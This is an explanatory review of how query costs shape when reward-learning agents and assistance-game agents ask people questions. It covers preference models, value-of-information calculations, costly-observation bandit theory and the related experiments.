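# The cost of asking people questions in active reward learning and assistance games

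## Why agents ask questions and what a question costs

Active reward learning and assistance games are two approaches to building AI agents that don't initially know what a person wants and learn it partly by asking questions, called queries. The agent might, for example, show a person two ways of doing a task and ask which is better. The answer helps the agent, but answering takes time and attention, and many questions in a row can be annoying. Many models of these agents therefore subtract a query cost, *c*, from the agent's objective for each question.

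The query cost, *c*, stands in for the human burden, which is the time, mental effort, interruption or irritation that questions cause a person. The two can differ widely, since a designer can set *c* to 0.01 or to 50 without finding out how tiresome the questions are. The choice still strongly affects behaviour, because an agent will ask about any detail that might help if *c* is near zero, but will act on its best guess if *c* is very high.

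Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, describe a request to book a flight to London that leaves out the traveller's budget, preferred departure time and tolerance for layovers. However capable the agent is, it has to ask the traveller for some of these facts.

### Reward models and preference queries

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible, where the reward is a number that scores its behaviour. In a video game, the score can serve as the reward. For cleaning a table or scrambling an egg, nobody knows how to write a suitable formula, and a rough one may produce behaviour that scores well but doesn't satisfy people. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) instead learned the scoring function from people's judgments. This function is called a reward model, and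 it scores behaviour by how much a person would like it. Language model developers also use reward models, which take a prompt and a response and output a single number. *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026) describes this kind of model as a proxy for human preference.

A reinforcement learning system may need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, which is too much for a person to watch and score, so researchers train a reward model to do most of the scoring. Christiano and colleagues' system runs three processes at once. The agent acts to raise its predicted reward, the system picks pairs of short clips of that behaviour for a person to compare, and the reward model adjusts to fit all the answers so far. People gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment, and the reward model supplied the rest.

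Each question in that system was a preference query. The person watched two clips, each lasting one to two seconds, and chose the better one, called them equally good, or declined to compare them, in which case the system dropped the pair. Contractors took three to five seconds to answer an average query, but each task needed several hundred to several thousand comparisons, which took between 30 minutes and 5 hours of human time.

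The same experiments also used a simulated user, a program that answers the agent's questions in place of a person. It always preferred the clip with the higher true reward. Simulated users make experiments cheap, but they do not get tired or irritated, so researchers can use them to count questions but not to measure how much answering burdens a person.

### How people answer: the Bradley–Terry model

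To learn from answers, the agent needs an assumption about how a person's answer relates to what the person wants. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry presented in 1952. If *r*(A) and *r*(B) are the rewards of two options, the probability that the person picks A is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

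Researchers call a person who answers this way noisily rational. Such a person is more likely to choose the better option, but makes more mistakes when the options are close in reward. If the rewards are equal, the person chooses each option with a 50% chance. The chance of choosing the better option rises to 73% when the rewards differ by 1, and to 95% when they differ by 3. Christiano and colleagues compare this with Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts how likely one is to beat the other.

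Training uses the formula to find the rewards that make the observed answers most probable. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this as logistic regression on reward differences. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that economists know the formula as the binary logit model of choice.

Only the gap between two rewards affects the prediction, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) also stresses. Adding 5 to every reward does not change the prediction, so comparisons cannot reveal whether both options were good or both were bad. The size of a reward unit comes from how consistently people choose and has no link to minutes or money. This makes *c* hard to set, because a designer cannot tell from the answers how many units of reward a minute of the person's time is worth.

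People's answers don't fit the model perfectly. Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance that a person answers at random, since people make mistakes even when the better option is obvious. Half of those random answers will be right by luck, so the assumption caps accuracy at 95%. Other errors are less random. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that people judge under time pressure and ambiguity, and may favour a response because it is longer or sounds confident. When answers from people who want different things are pooled, the fitted model determines whose preferences count, without anyone having decided this. An agent that overestimates how reliable people's answers are will also overestimate the value of asking.

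### Choosing questions and acting on the answers

In active learning, a learner chooses which examples a person should label instead of using whatever labels it is given. Active reward learning applies this to reward models. The agent asks the questions it expects will teach it the most about what the person wants.

Active reinforcement learning is a related problem in which the agent sees a reward only if it incurs a query cost. Krueger, Evans and colleagues (2020) define the problem in *Active Reinforcement Learning* and give the example of clinical trials, where the reward is a patient's outcome and observing it requires an expensive medical test. The agent tries to maximize total reward minus total query cost. Knowing the rewards has no value in itself, so a query is worthwhile only if it leads to better actions.

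In an assistance game, a person and an agent are two players who try to maximize the same reward function, which only the person knows. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced this framework in 2016 as cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. Christiano and colleagues regard their method as an instance of it in which the person can only state preferences. In the general game, the agent can ask questions as well as act or wait, and the effort of answering can count as a loss to both players because they share the reward.

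There are two common ways to score a possible question. Information gain is the expected reduction in the agent's uncertainty. Value of information is the expected improvement in the agent's later decisions, before subtracting the query cost. Dong and colleagues write the second as a short calculation. Let *b* be the agent's current beliefs about what the person wants, and let *V*(*b*) be the expected reward of the best action under those beliefs. Each possible answer *y* to a question *q* would change the beliefs to *b*<sub>*y*</sub>. Then

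$$\mathrm{VoI}(q) = \sum_{y} P(y \mid q, b)\, V(b_y) - V(b)$$

The agent finds the question with the largest value after subtracting *c*. If the result is positive it asks, and otherwise it acts.

### A worked example

Suppose a person wants either A or B. The agent assigns probability 0.7 to the person wanting A and 0.3 to the person wanting B. It earns 10 if it does what the person wants and loses 10 if it does the other thing.

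If the agent acts now, it should do A, and it can expect 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4. If it asks first and gets a true answer, it will always do the right thing and earn 10 − *c*, where *c* is the cost of the question. Asking is therefore better when *c* is below 6. This 6 is the value of information, and it equals the 0.3 chance that the agent's guess is wrong multiplied by the 20-point difference between a right action and a wrong one.

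The question is worth less if the person sometimes answers wrongly. If 90% of answers are right, an agent that follows them expects 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10 = 8, so the question is worth 4. At 70%, the agent expects 4, the same as without asking, so the question is worth nothing. An answer of "A" makes the agent surer of the choice it would have made anyway, and an answer of "B" only makes the two options equally good. For any accuracy *q* of at least 70%, the question is worth 20*q* − 14.

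| Share of answers that are right | Expected reward after asking, before the cost | Value of information | Information gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10 | 6 | 0.88 |
| 90% | 8 | 4 | 0.46 |
| 70% | 4 | 0 | 0.10 |

The last column shows why the choice of measure matters. At 70% accuracy the answer still reduces the agent's uncertainty by a tenth of a bit, so an agent that considers only information gain would have some reason to ask. Information gain also does not depend on the stakes. If a right action earned 1 and a wrong one lost 1, a true answer would still provide 0.88 bits, but its value would fall from 6 to 0.6. Dong and colleagues make the same objection to agents that ask whenever their confidence drops below a fixed threshold, because the threshold does not change when a mistake becomes more serious.

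The calculation depends on the agent's own probabilities, which may be wrong. An agent that gives A a probability of 0.95 when 0.7 is justified will value a true answer at 1 instead of 6. If the query cost is 2, it won't ask even though it should. Dong and colleagues' method gets its probabilities by prompting a language model, so it is open to this kind of error.

### What the cost stands for

Time is the easiest part of the burden of answering questions to measure, because the seconds a person spends on each comparison are recorded and a designer can convert them into a wage cost.

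Mental effort varies with the type of question. *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems* (Boutilier, 2002) gives each question its own cost *c*(*q*), which covers the mental burden, the time and the work of computing an answer. Its main example is the standard gamble, which asks whether the user would prefer a guaranteed outcome to a lottery that yields the best outcome with a stated probability and the worst one otherwise. This is harder to answer than a question comparing two clips of a simulated robot. Christiano and colleagues chose comparisons partly because people in some domains found them easier than giving numerical scores.

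How much a question interrupts other work depends on when it arrives. Krueger and colleagues point out that keeping someone "on-call", ready to answer without delay, has a cost of its own, even before any question is asked. A per-question cost leaves out the time spent waiting, which could be a whole afternoon for a single question. They suggest a query cost that varies with the situation and that a person could set as the work goes on.

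Annoyance from repetition depends on how many questions came before, but a constant cost *c* is the same for the tenth question as for the first. Dong and colleagues define the cost of a dialogue over its whole history, so it could include growing irritation, but their decision rule assigns every question the same cost. For simplicity, Boutilier also assumes that each question's cost doesn't depend on the user's preferences, though he grants that such dependence would often be reasonable.

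An agent can also burden the person by not asking. If it guesses wrong, the person may have to correct it, which means giving feedback after the agent has acted and without being asked. The loss of 10 in the A-or-B example has to include this burden, or the agent will ask too seldom.

### From decision analysis to reward learning

Ronald Howard, an engineer at Stanford University, set out the idea of pricing information in a 1966 paper, "Information Value Theory", which Howard and Matheson reprinted in *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis* (1984). Howard started from a gap in Claude Shannon's theory of communication, which measures information by probabilities alone. Under Shannon's theory, news of losing everything on the stock market carries as much information as news of eating whale steak for supper, if the two events are equally likely. A decision maker also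 has to consider the consequences of each event.

Howard's example was a company bidding for a contract. Its own cost could lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and the lowest rival bid anywhere between 0 and 2, with all values equally likely. The best bid was 5/4, for an expected profit of 27/96. Howard then worked out the most the company should pay a clairvoyant. Knowing its own cost in advance would add only 1/96 to the expected profit, while knowing the rival bid would add 27/96, because the company could use it to decide whether to win the contract and at what price. Knowing both would add 29/96, slightly more than the sum of the two separate values. No real source of information can be worth more than a clairvoyant. In the A-or-B example, this limits the value of a question to 6, however well the agent words it.

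Preference elicitation, the study of how software can find out what a user wants, adopted the same reasoning. An early method by Urszula Chajewska, Daphne Koller and Ronald Parr always asked the single question with the greatest expected value of information. Boutilier objected that looking one question ahead can undervalue asking, since several answers together may change a decision that no single answer would change. In the example above, one answer with 70% accuracy is worth nothing, so an agent that looks only one question ahead would never ask. But after a first answer of "B" the agent is undecided, and a second answer with independent errors is then worth 4. The first answer will be "B" 42% of the time, so a plan to ask once, and again only after a "B", is worth 1.68 before costs. The plan needs 1.42 questions on average, so it is worthwhile if *c* is below about 1.18.

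Researchers in reward learning adopted the same principle and also found it hard to apply. Christiano and colleagues wrote that queries should ideally be chosen by their expected value of information, but left this to future work. Instead, they picked the pairs on which several copies of the reward model disagreed most, which made performance worse on some tasks. Krueger and colleagues studied the multi-armed bandit, a repeated choice among options with unknown payoffs. They judged that even in this setting the long-term value of seeing a reward was intractable to compute, so they used heuristics.

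## Theory: how a price on reward observations changes the best policy

Krueger and colleagues begin with the multi-armed bandit, where the effect of a query cost is easiest to see. In each of *n* rounds, an agent chooses one of *K* options, called arms. Each arm gives random rewards around a fixed average that the agent doesn't know. The agent sees every reward it earns in an ordinary bandit, but in the active version it still earns every reward and sees it only if it pays the query cost *c*.

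The agent tries to keep its expected regret low:

$$\mathrm{Regret}_n = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{n}\left(\mu^* - R_t + c\,Q_t\right)\right]$$

Here μ\* is the average reward of the best arm, *R*<sub>*t*</sub> is the reward in round *t*, and *Q*<sub>*t*</sub> is 1 if the agent pays to see that reward and 0 if it doesn't. Regret is the reward the agent loses by choosing worse arms, plus what it pays for questions. An agent that knew the best arm from the start would have zero expected regret, because it would choose that arm every time and never ask.

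If *c* is zero, the problem is an ordinary bandit. If *c* is much larger than the differences in reward between arms, the cost of asking far exceeds the reward lost while learning, so the agent should find a good arm with as few questions as possible. Intermediate values of *c* are harder, because methods that lose little reward while learning tend to leave more doubt about which arm is best.

### A known arm and an unknown arm

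Suppose one arm always gives a reward of 0.5. A second arm also gives a fixed reward, but the agent knows only that it is equally likely to be 0.8 or 0.2. Both arms have an expected reward of 0.5, so trying the second arm in the first round doesn't lower the agent's expected reward for that round.

If the agent pays to see that first reward, it learns which case it is in. Half the time the arm pays 0.8, and the agent gains an extra 0.3 in each of the remaining *n* − 1 rounds. The other half of the time it goes back to the known arm. The observation is therefore worth

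$$0.5 \times 0.3 \times (n-1) = 0.15\,(n-1)$$

The highest price worth paying for an answer rises with the horizon, the number of rounds *n*. At a price of *c* = 2, the agent should ask if there are at least 15 rounds, and at *c* = 50, if there are at least 335. An answer in round *t* is worth 0.15(*n* − *t*), which falls as *t* increases, so the agent should ask immediately or not at all.

### Asking first, then stopping for good

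The same reasoning applies to bandits in general. An agent that doesn't ask in one round enters the next with the same information and one fewer round to use it, so a question that wasn't worth its price before still isn't. As Krueger and colleagues point out, the best policy therefore queries for some number of rounds and then stops permanently.

Schur, Lago and Fiez (2026), in *The Price of Knowledge*, proved that an agent can do as well with this pattern as with any other policy, including those that choose randomly or alternate between asking and not asking. Their proof rearranges any such policy so that all the rounds with questions come first, in their original order. The agent then picks one action at random from those the original policy would have taken without asking, and repeats it until the end. The expected reward and the total payments stay the same, because the rewards don't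 change over time and the agent learned nothing in the rounds without questions.

The rearrangement also works only if a question costs the same whenever the agent asks it. If ten questions in a row annoy a person more than ten spread over a month, moving them all to the start raises the true cost.

### Why the worst case is harder

*Active Reinforcement Learning with Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Schulze and Evans, 2018) describes a medical trial of two cheap treatments in which doctors' evaluations cost £5,000 for each additional patient. After 200 patients, the difference between the treatments is tiny. An ordinary bandit algorithm cannot take this cost into account when deciding whether to continue.

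Small differences like this one determine how fast regret can grow. To tell apart two arms whose averages differ by Δ, an agent needs roughly 1/Δ² observations. In an ordinary bandit, each observation of the worse arm loses only Δ, so learning which arm is better costs about 1/Δ in total. Guessing wrong costs up to *n*Δ. The most difficult gap is the one that makes these two amounts equal:

$$\frac{1}{\Delta} = n\Delta \quad\Rightarrow\quad \Delta = n^{-1/2}, \quad \text{regret} \approx n^{1/2}$$

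With a query cost, each observation costs *c* however small the gap is. Learning then costs about *c*/Δ², and the balance moves:

$$\frac{c}{\Delta^2} = n\Delta \quad\Rightarrow\quad \Delta = \left(\frac{c}{n}\right)^{1/3}, \quad \text{regret} \approx c^{1/3}\,n^{2/3}$$

If we ignore constant factors and set *c* to 1, worst-case regret over 10,000 rounds rises from 100 to about 464, and over a million rounds from 1,000 to 10,000.

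Krueger and colleagues took the *n*<sup>2/3</sup> rate from partial monitoring, the study of decisions with incomplete feedback. Problems in that field fall into four classes, "trivial", "easy", "hard" and "hopeless", and a price on observations moves bandits from easy to hard. Tucker, Biddulph and colleagues (2023), in *Bandits with Costly Reward Observations*, then proved that every algorithm has worst-case regret of at least order *c*<sup>1/3</sup>*n*<sup>2/3</sup>. This bound grows fairly slowly with the price *c*. If *c* rises eightfold, worst-case regret only doubles, because a well-designed agent asks about a quarter as many questions and accepts more mistakes.

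The *n*<sup>2/3</sup> rate applies when the gap between arms is the worst possible for the given horizon. When the gap is fixed, an agent can do far better. *Query-Reward Tradeoffs in Multi-Armed Bandits* (Merlis, Efroni and Mannor, 2021) showed that if a single arm is best, a number of queries proportional to the logarithm of *n* is enough. If two or more arms tie for best, the agent generally needs more, because it cannot distinguish an exact tie from a very small difference. If an agent keeps making unnecessary queries, its regret grows in proportion to *n*, however low the price.

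Schur and colleagues showed that when there is a single best arm and rewards are normally distributed with variance σ², long-run regret is at least 2σ² log *n* times a sum over the arms. Each worse arm adds (Δ + *c*)/Δ² to the sum, where Δ is its gap to the best arm and *c* is the price of an observation. The best arm adds *c*/Δ², where Δ is its gap to the runner-up. For two arms that differ by 0.3, the sum is 3.3 if observations are free and 25.6 if *c* is 1, and payments for questions make up 22.2 of the 25.6. The best arm adds to the sum because the agent has to pay to confirm that it is the best, whereas in an ordinary bandit choosing the best arm adds no regret.

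### Why standard exploration rules fail

Looking only one question ahead can undervalue asking, as Boutilier objected, and in a bandit with a query cost it makes an agent stop asking too early. A variant of the example with the known and unknown arms shows how much this can lose. The known arm still pays 0.5, but the unknown arm now pays either 1 or 0, and the chance of a 1 is again equally likely to be 80% or 20%.

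The first observation is worth 0.09(*n* − 1), less than before because the answer is no longer conclusive. If the agent pays for it and sees a 0, it gives the good case a probability of only 20%, so it expects 0.32 from the unknown arm and prefers the known one. If it asked again and saw a 1, the odds would return to even and both arms would look equally good. One more answer cannot make the unknown arm look better than the known one, so an agent that looks one observation ahead stops asking at any price.

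With 1,000 rounds left, that is a large mistake. The agent could ask once more and, if it sees a 1, ask a third time. This plan is worth about 28.6 before query costs and needs 1.32 questions on average, so it is worthwhile at any query cost below about 21.6.

Two popular approaches to exploration fail in a different way, because they never ask to see a reward if asking has a cost. Optimistic algorithms add a bonus to the estimated reward of unfamiliar actions, then act as if these raised estimates were correct. Thompson sampling draws one possible set of rewards at random from the agent's beliefs and acts as if it were true. Both work in ordinary bandits because trying an action reveals its reward without a query cost. But, as Schulze and Evans explain, an agent that acts as if it already knows the rewards has no reason to incur a cost to see them.

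They found a similar failure in temporal-difference learning, which estimates the value of each action from experience. Taking an action and asking to see its reward always scores exactly *c* lower than taking the same action without asking. So the algorithm learns never to ask, even where the answer would improve many later decisions. These methods can still choose which arm to try, but they need a separate rule for when to ask.

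In principle, an agent could calculate the best policy exactly by working backwards from the last round through every possible set of observations. Krueger and colleagues estimate that this involves around *n*<sup>2*K*</sup> cases for *K* arms that pay 0 or 1 over *n* rounds. With two arms and 10,000 rounds, that is 10<sup>16</sup> cases.

### The mind-changing cost heuristic

Their approximation for bandits compares the price of changing the agent's mind with the loss it risks by not doing so. The agent estimates *m*, the number of observations in a row it would take to bring its estimate for the second-best arm up to its estimate for the best one. It also estimates the regret it should expect if it committed to its current favourite for the rest of the task. It pays to see the next reward only if

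$$c\,m < \alpha \times \text{expected regret from committing now}$$

The constant α sets how readily the agent asks. An ordinary bandit algorithm chooses the arms until the inequality fails. The agent then stops asking and pulls only the arm it estimates to be best.

The rule gives nearly the right answer in the example with fixed payouts of 0.8 or 0.2. One observation reveals which payout applies, so *m* is 1. Committing to either arm has a 50% chance of losing 0.3 per round, an expected regret of 0.15*n*. With α = 1, the agent asks if *c* is below 0.15*n*, while the exact limit is 0.15(*n* − 1). Because *m* counts several observations at once, the rule can also justify a series of questions when a single answer would change nothing.

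Krueger and colleagues tested the heuristic on simulated arms over 10,000 rounds, with *c* set to 2 and to 50. They compared it with three methods:

- a value-of-information method that looks several observations ahead
- a rule that asks with probability 1/*t* in round *t*
- an algorithm that stops asking once it selects only one arm

The heuristic never quite beat the best alternative, but its results were more consistent when the price *c* changed. The last two methods ignore *c*, so they sometimes did badly. In another test, with six arms and *c* = 2, the heuristic had slightly lower regret than an algorithm that stopped asking at a preset time, and it was much less sensitive to how its parameter was set. This robustness is useful in practice because a designer would have to guess a good stopping time in advance.

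### Tasks with many states

In most tasks, an agent's actions affect which situation, or state, it faces next. Reinforcement learning researchers model such tasks as Markov decision processes, in which the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action. The agent still chooses an action and whether to observe its reward at a cost of *c*, but now it also has to consider its current state.

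Some states aren't worth asking about because every policy passes through them. Every game of chess begins from the same position, so learning its value cannot improve any move. Krueger and colleagues built a ten-step environment, the "long-Y", in which the agent follows a single path to a fork near the end. Only the two states beyond the fork are worth asking about. An agent that tries to learn the whole reward function would waste most of its questions on the path.

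The agent also pays nothing to see which state it reaches, so it can explore how its actions move it around before it asks any questions, and in some tasks it should. If it finds, for instance, that every corridor leads to the same room, it doesn't need to ask about that room. A bandit agent can't do this, because the reward is the only thing it can learn about an arm. Trying an arm that looks worse is pointless unless the agent also pays to see the reward.

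Krueger and colleagues tested two ways to decide how often to ask about each state and action. One simulates several querying plans in environments that fit the agent's current beliefs and picks the plan that does best. The other estimates the value of knowing one reward, by comparing an agent that knows it with one that doesn't, and sets the number of questions to

$$N(s,a) = \frac{k \times E \times \mathrm{VoI}}{c}$$

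where *E* is the number of episodes left and *k* controls the agent's eagerness to ask. If knowing a reward would add 0.02 per episode, 1,000 episodes remain, *c* is 10 and *k* is 1, the agent asks about it twice.

They ran these methods for 4,096 episodes at prices of 1 and 10. In the long-Y, the value-of-information methods did better because they didn't ask about the unavoidable states. In a ten-step chain with a reward only at the end, the simulation methods did better. The value-of-information methods collected more reward, but their extra spending on questions exceeded the extra reward. They also asked too little in the early episodes, when answers are most useful. At a price of 10, an agent that never asked did remarkably well in the chain, probably because the task was hard and the agent's initial beliefs about rewards were optimistic.

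These results can't rank the methods reliably, because the environments were tiny, the agent knew how its actions would move it, and the researchers had tuned the simple baselines by hand using earlier experiments. Krueger and colleagues warn against reading the results as a rigorous evaluation. The results do show that asking equally often about every state wastes questions.

### Planning questions with tree search

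Schulze and Evans tried to get closer to the exact solution. They treated the agent's beliefs as part of the state, so that accepting a penalty to observe a reward becomes an action that moves the agent to a better-informed state. The agent can then plan its questions the same way it plans its other actions. To do this, they adapted BAMCP, a Monte Carlo tree search algorithm that simulates many possible futures, builds a tree of choices and outcomes, and picks the action with the best average result.

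BAMCP did badly at first because its simulations undervalued questions. Beyond the edge of the search tree, a simple learned policy chose the actions, and it learned only from rewards the agent had already asked to see. In the simulations, the policy therefore didn't use the answers to new questions. Asking seemed to add a cost without any benefit, so the agent rarely asked, and the policy had little data to learn from.

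Their improved version, BAMCP++, lets the policy learn from simulated rewards as well. It also averages several simulations before choosing which branches to explore further, so one unlucky simulation doesn't rule out a question.

They tested BAMCP and BAMCP++ on two arms with a 20% and an 80% chance of giving a reward of 1, at *c* = 0.5. With 30 rounds, the best policy starts by asking, but BAMCP almost never asked. With more than 15 rounds, BAMCP++ did nearly as well as an agent that asks for about three observations and otherwise always picks the better arm. On shorter tasks it asked too little, because asking helps there only if the agent then plays almost perfectly, and in most simulated futures it doesn't. With 15 rounds, even after 100,000 simulations, the estimated value of asking was lower than that of not asking, although asking was the better choice.

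They then compared BAMCP++ with two simpler methods on larger tasks. First-N asks about each action the first *N* times the agent takes it in a given state. The second is a version of the mind-changing cost heuristic for tasks with many states. In "late fork" tasks, the agent has a choice only near the end. In "early fork" tasks, it has a choice only at the start, so every later reward matters. The table gives the average total reward after query costs.

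| Task | BAMCP++ | Mind-changing cost heuristic | First-N |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 random tasks | 60.2 | 48.5 | 55.7 |
| Late fork, size 4, 30 episodes | 28.2 | 25.1 | 26.1 |
| Late fork, size 4, 50 episodes | 45.2 | 41.7 | 46.3 |
| Early fork, size 5, 30 episodes | 23.8 | 22.8 | 23.7 |
| Early fork, size 5, 50 episodes | 32.9 | 39.3 | 42.9 |

BAMCP++ won on the random tasks without asking more questions. On the fork tasks with 50 episodes it lost to First-N, by a wide margin in the early fork. That task takes 250 steps, and 200,000 simulations per step covered too little of the large search tree. Longer tasks also gave First-N more time to benefit from its indiscriminate questions. The tests also suited First-N because all the rewards were about equally noisy and one value of *N* worked everywhere. If some rewards were much noisier than others, the agent would need to ask about the noisy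 ones many more times.

The comparison gave the mind-changing cost heuristic an advantage, because the researchers retuned it for each kind of task. Without retuning, it queried far too often. The robustness that Krueger and colleagues saw in bandits did not carry over to this version.

Vandenhof, in *Asking for Help with a Cost in Reinforcement Learning*, used a neural network to apply the value of information to a related problem, in which the agent could get advice from a teacher in any state at a fixed cost. In a maze and in the Atari game Freeway, the method outperformed the baselines and earned more than reinforcement learning without a teacher.

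### Stopping rules with guarantees

Krueger and colleagues' heuristic has no regret guarantee. Tucker and colleagues designed algorithms that have one, motivated partly by content moderation. A platform has to decide about short-lived messages immediately, and it must pay someone to check a decision to find out whether it was right.

Their simplest method, Fixed-N, turns a suitable ordinary bandit algorithm into one that accounts for the price. Suppose the ordinary algorithm's regret after *n* observed rounds is at most *K*√*n*, where *K* is now a constant and not the number of arms. If the agent pays for *n* observations during a task of *T* rounds, its total regret is at most

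$$cn + \frac{TK}{\sqrt{n}}$$

More questions raise the first term and lower the second. The sum is smallest at *n* = (*TK*/2*c*)<sup>2/3</sup>, which gives the same *c*<sup>1/3</sup>*T*<sup>2/3</sup> growth as the lower bound. The agent can calculate this number before it starts, but it will then ask just as many questions when one arm is obviously better as when the arms are nearly equal.

A second algorithm, Worth-it-Width, adjusts to what the agent has seen. It keeps a range of plausible values for each arm and stops asking once it knows which arm is best, or once no other arm could plausibly beat its choice by more than

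$$w = \left(\frac{8c\,\log(2kT/\delta)}{T}\right)^{1/3}$$

Here *k* is the number of arms and δ is the acceptable chance that the ranges are wrong. With two arms, 10,000 rounds, *c* = 1 and δ = 5%, *w* is about 0.22. The algorithm doesn't resolve smaller differences between the arms, because the questions could cost more than choosing the worse arm.

Delta Max Regret is the most flexible of the three. It calculates an upper limit, Φ, on the regret the agent could suffer per round given its observations *O*<sub>*t*</sub>, and asks if one more observation *o*<sub>*t*</sub> would lower that limit enough over the remaining rounds:

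$$c \le (T-t)\left[\Phi(O_t) - \Phi(O_t \cup \{o_t\})\right]$$

Unlike the other two, this rule can vary with the situation. In a contextual bandit, the agent sees some information, such as a description of the user, before each choice. It can skip the question for a familiar kind of user and still ask when an unusual one arrives, so it does not have to stop asking permanently.

Tucker and colleagues compared the methods on two simulated arms at *c* = 1, over 1,000 to 100,000 rounds. Neither Delta Max Regret nor the mind-changing cost heuristic did better in every setting. The heuristic committed to an arm earlier and picked the wrong one much more often. This did little harm when the arms were similar or the task was short, but Delta Max Regret did better with larger gaps between the arms and longer tasks. Tucker and colleagues left BAMCP++ out of the main comparison because its heavy computation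 had limited the original bandit tests to 40 rounds.

They also replayed records from Yahoo's front page, where the site had shown articles at random, and charged the algorithm 0.01 or 0.1 for each reward it observed. Over 1,000 rounds, Delta Max Regret did as well as a model that had trained on all the data and was charged nothing. Fixed-N did poorly because it asked for more observations than it needed. The rewards came from records and the researchers chose the charges, so the test measures how well the algorithm economizes on observations but not how users would react to being asked.

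### Asking about two actions during a task

An agent that can only query the reward of its latest action learns about mistakes after making them. In *Active Reward Learning from Online Preferences*, Myers, Bıyık and Sadigh (2023) designed a robot that asks a person beforehand which of two possible actions is better. In their example, a car is stuck behind a slower one. An impatient driver would want to overtake on the right and a cautious one would want to slow down, so the car asks which the driver prefers.

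The robot first trains on many versions of the task, each with a different reward function ω. From this it learns *Q*(*s*, *a*; ω), the total future reward of taking action *a* in state *s* if ω is what the person wants. During the task it keeps a probability for each ω and updates these probabilities after every answer. The value of its best action under beliefs *b* is

$$V(b) = \max_a\, \mathbb{E}_{\omega \sim b}\left[Q(s,a;\omega)\right]$$

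The robot uses this to calculate the value of information for each pair of actions, and asks about the pair with the highest value if that value exceeds a threshold *c*.

This calculation contains two opposing errors. It is too optimistic about acting now, because *Q* assumes the robot will know the person's wishes from the next step onwards. It is also too pessimistic, because it assumes the robot will never ask again. Myers and colleagues argue that the errors may partly cancel, because the robot is likely to ask when it would most need to know the person's wishes. They found that the method worked well in practice, but left the theoretical analysis to future work.

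The threshold has the same effect on the decision as a price of *c* per question. But the researchers chose it to get the number of questions they wanted, so it doesn't estimate what a question costs the driver.

Twenty-two people tried the method in a driving simulation. They also tried a method that asked questions when the value of its best action was uncertain, and another that asked at random moments. Each person answered questions over five drives per method.

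| Measure | Value of information | Uncertainty | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of questions | 8.2 | 10.3 | 8.8 |
| Same question asked in consecutive steps | 0 | 8.5 | 1.0 |
| Average difference from preferred speed | 7.9% | 14.7% | 11.3% |
| "Asked at important decision points" (out of 7) | 5.3 | 4.0 | 4.2 |

The value-of-information method asked significantly fewer questions than the uncertainty method, but not significantly fewer than the random one. Its advantage over random questions came mainly from asking at better moments, and it stayed closer to the speed people wanted. On most other ratings, including whether the car drove as people wished, its lead over the uncertainty method was not statistically significant.

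The method assumes that people answer instantly, which would be unrealistic in city traffic. Comparing two actions is also harder when they are small movements of a robot arm than when they are simple choices such as changing lanes. In the tests where a real robot arm pushed a cup to a target, a simulated expert answered the questions.

### Changing conditions and unequal prices

Later theory has relaxed some of the assumptions behind the early results, such as the assumption that average rewards stay fixed. *Linear contextual bandits with paid observations* (Baudry, Boyer and Rebeschini, 2025) studies contextual bandits whose average rewards may change in any way, even the most damaging one. The agent can also pay to see the rewards of actions it didn't take.

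They showed that one algorithm can handle both cases. If the rewards change adversarially, its regret grows as *T*<sup>2/3</sup>, apart from logarithmic factors. If the rewards are stable, its regret grows only logarithmically, because the agent becomes confident and rarely needs to ask. The algorithm doesn't have to be told in advance which case it faces, but it needs the exact frequency of each context, which a designer would normally have to estimate.

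*The Cost of Information* (2026) finds that a small allowance of free observations lowers the agent's total cost but does not change how fast regret grows. Above a critical size, the allowance also makes regret grow more slowly. A few free answers from each user would therefore save some effort without making the learning problem fundamentally easier.

Most of the earlier work also gives every question the same price. Schur and colleagues let the price depend on the action, since judging a short factual answer takes a person far less effort than judging a long mathematical proof. Their agent can also learn about one action from similar ones, so it can ask about an action with a low price and infer most of what it needs to know about a similar action with a high price.

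Their algorithm, C3-GP, searches for actions that might be better than the one it currently rates best, and gives lower priority to those that are expensive to ask about. In a simulation where the expensive actions were easy to predict from cheaper ones, its regret barely changed as the highest price rose to around 40, while the regret of Fixed-N and Worth-it-Width increased. Those two methods were designed for a single price, so the researchers ran them as if every question cost the maximum. C3-GP also outperformed them on a task built from power plant records, in which 16 actions had randomly chosen prices between 1 and 5.

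## How assistance games weigh asking against acting and waiting

In the bandit problems above, the person only supplies rewards, which the agent can observe by accepting a penalty. In an assistance game, the person is also a player who shares the agent's reward, does part of the task, and loses time by answering the agent's questions.

### The formal game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, build the game from these parts:

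- a set of states *S*
- a set of actions for the person, *A*<sup>H</sup>, and another for the agent, *A*<sup>R</sup>
- a rule *T* that gives the chance of each next state, given the current state and both actions
- a set Θ of reward parameters, where each θ describes one thing the person might want
- a reward function *R*(*s*, *a*<sup>H</sup>, *a*<sup>R</sup>; θ)
- a starting distribution *P*<sub>0</sub> over states and values of θ, which both players know
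- a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less

The game begins with a random draw of a state and a value of θ. The person sees θ and the agent doesn't. In each step, both players see the state, choose their actions and observe what the other did. They are looking for the pair of policies, π<sup>H</sup> for the person and π<sup>R</sup> for the agent, with the highest expected total reward:

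$$J(\pi^H, \pi^R) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^{t} R(s_t, a^H_t, a^R_t; \theta)\right]$$

The person teaches and the agent learns when doing so raises the shared reward, although this formula doesn't explicitly require either. In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a person makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple. A robot watches and then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple is worth 1 − θ, and the robot initially treats every θ between 0 and 1 as equally likely.

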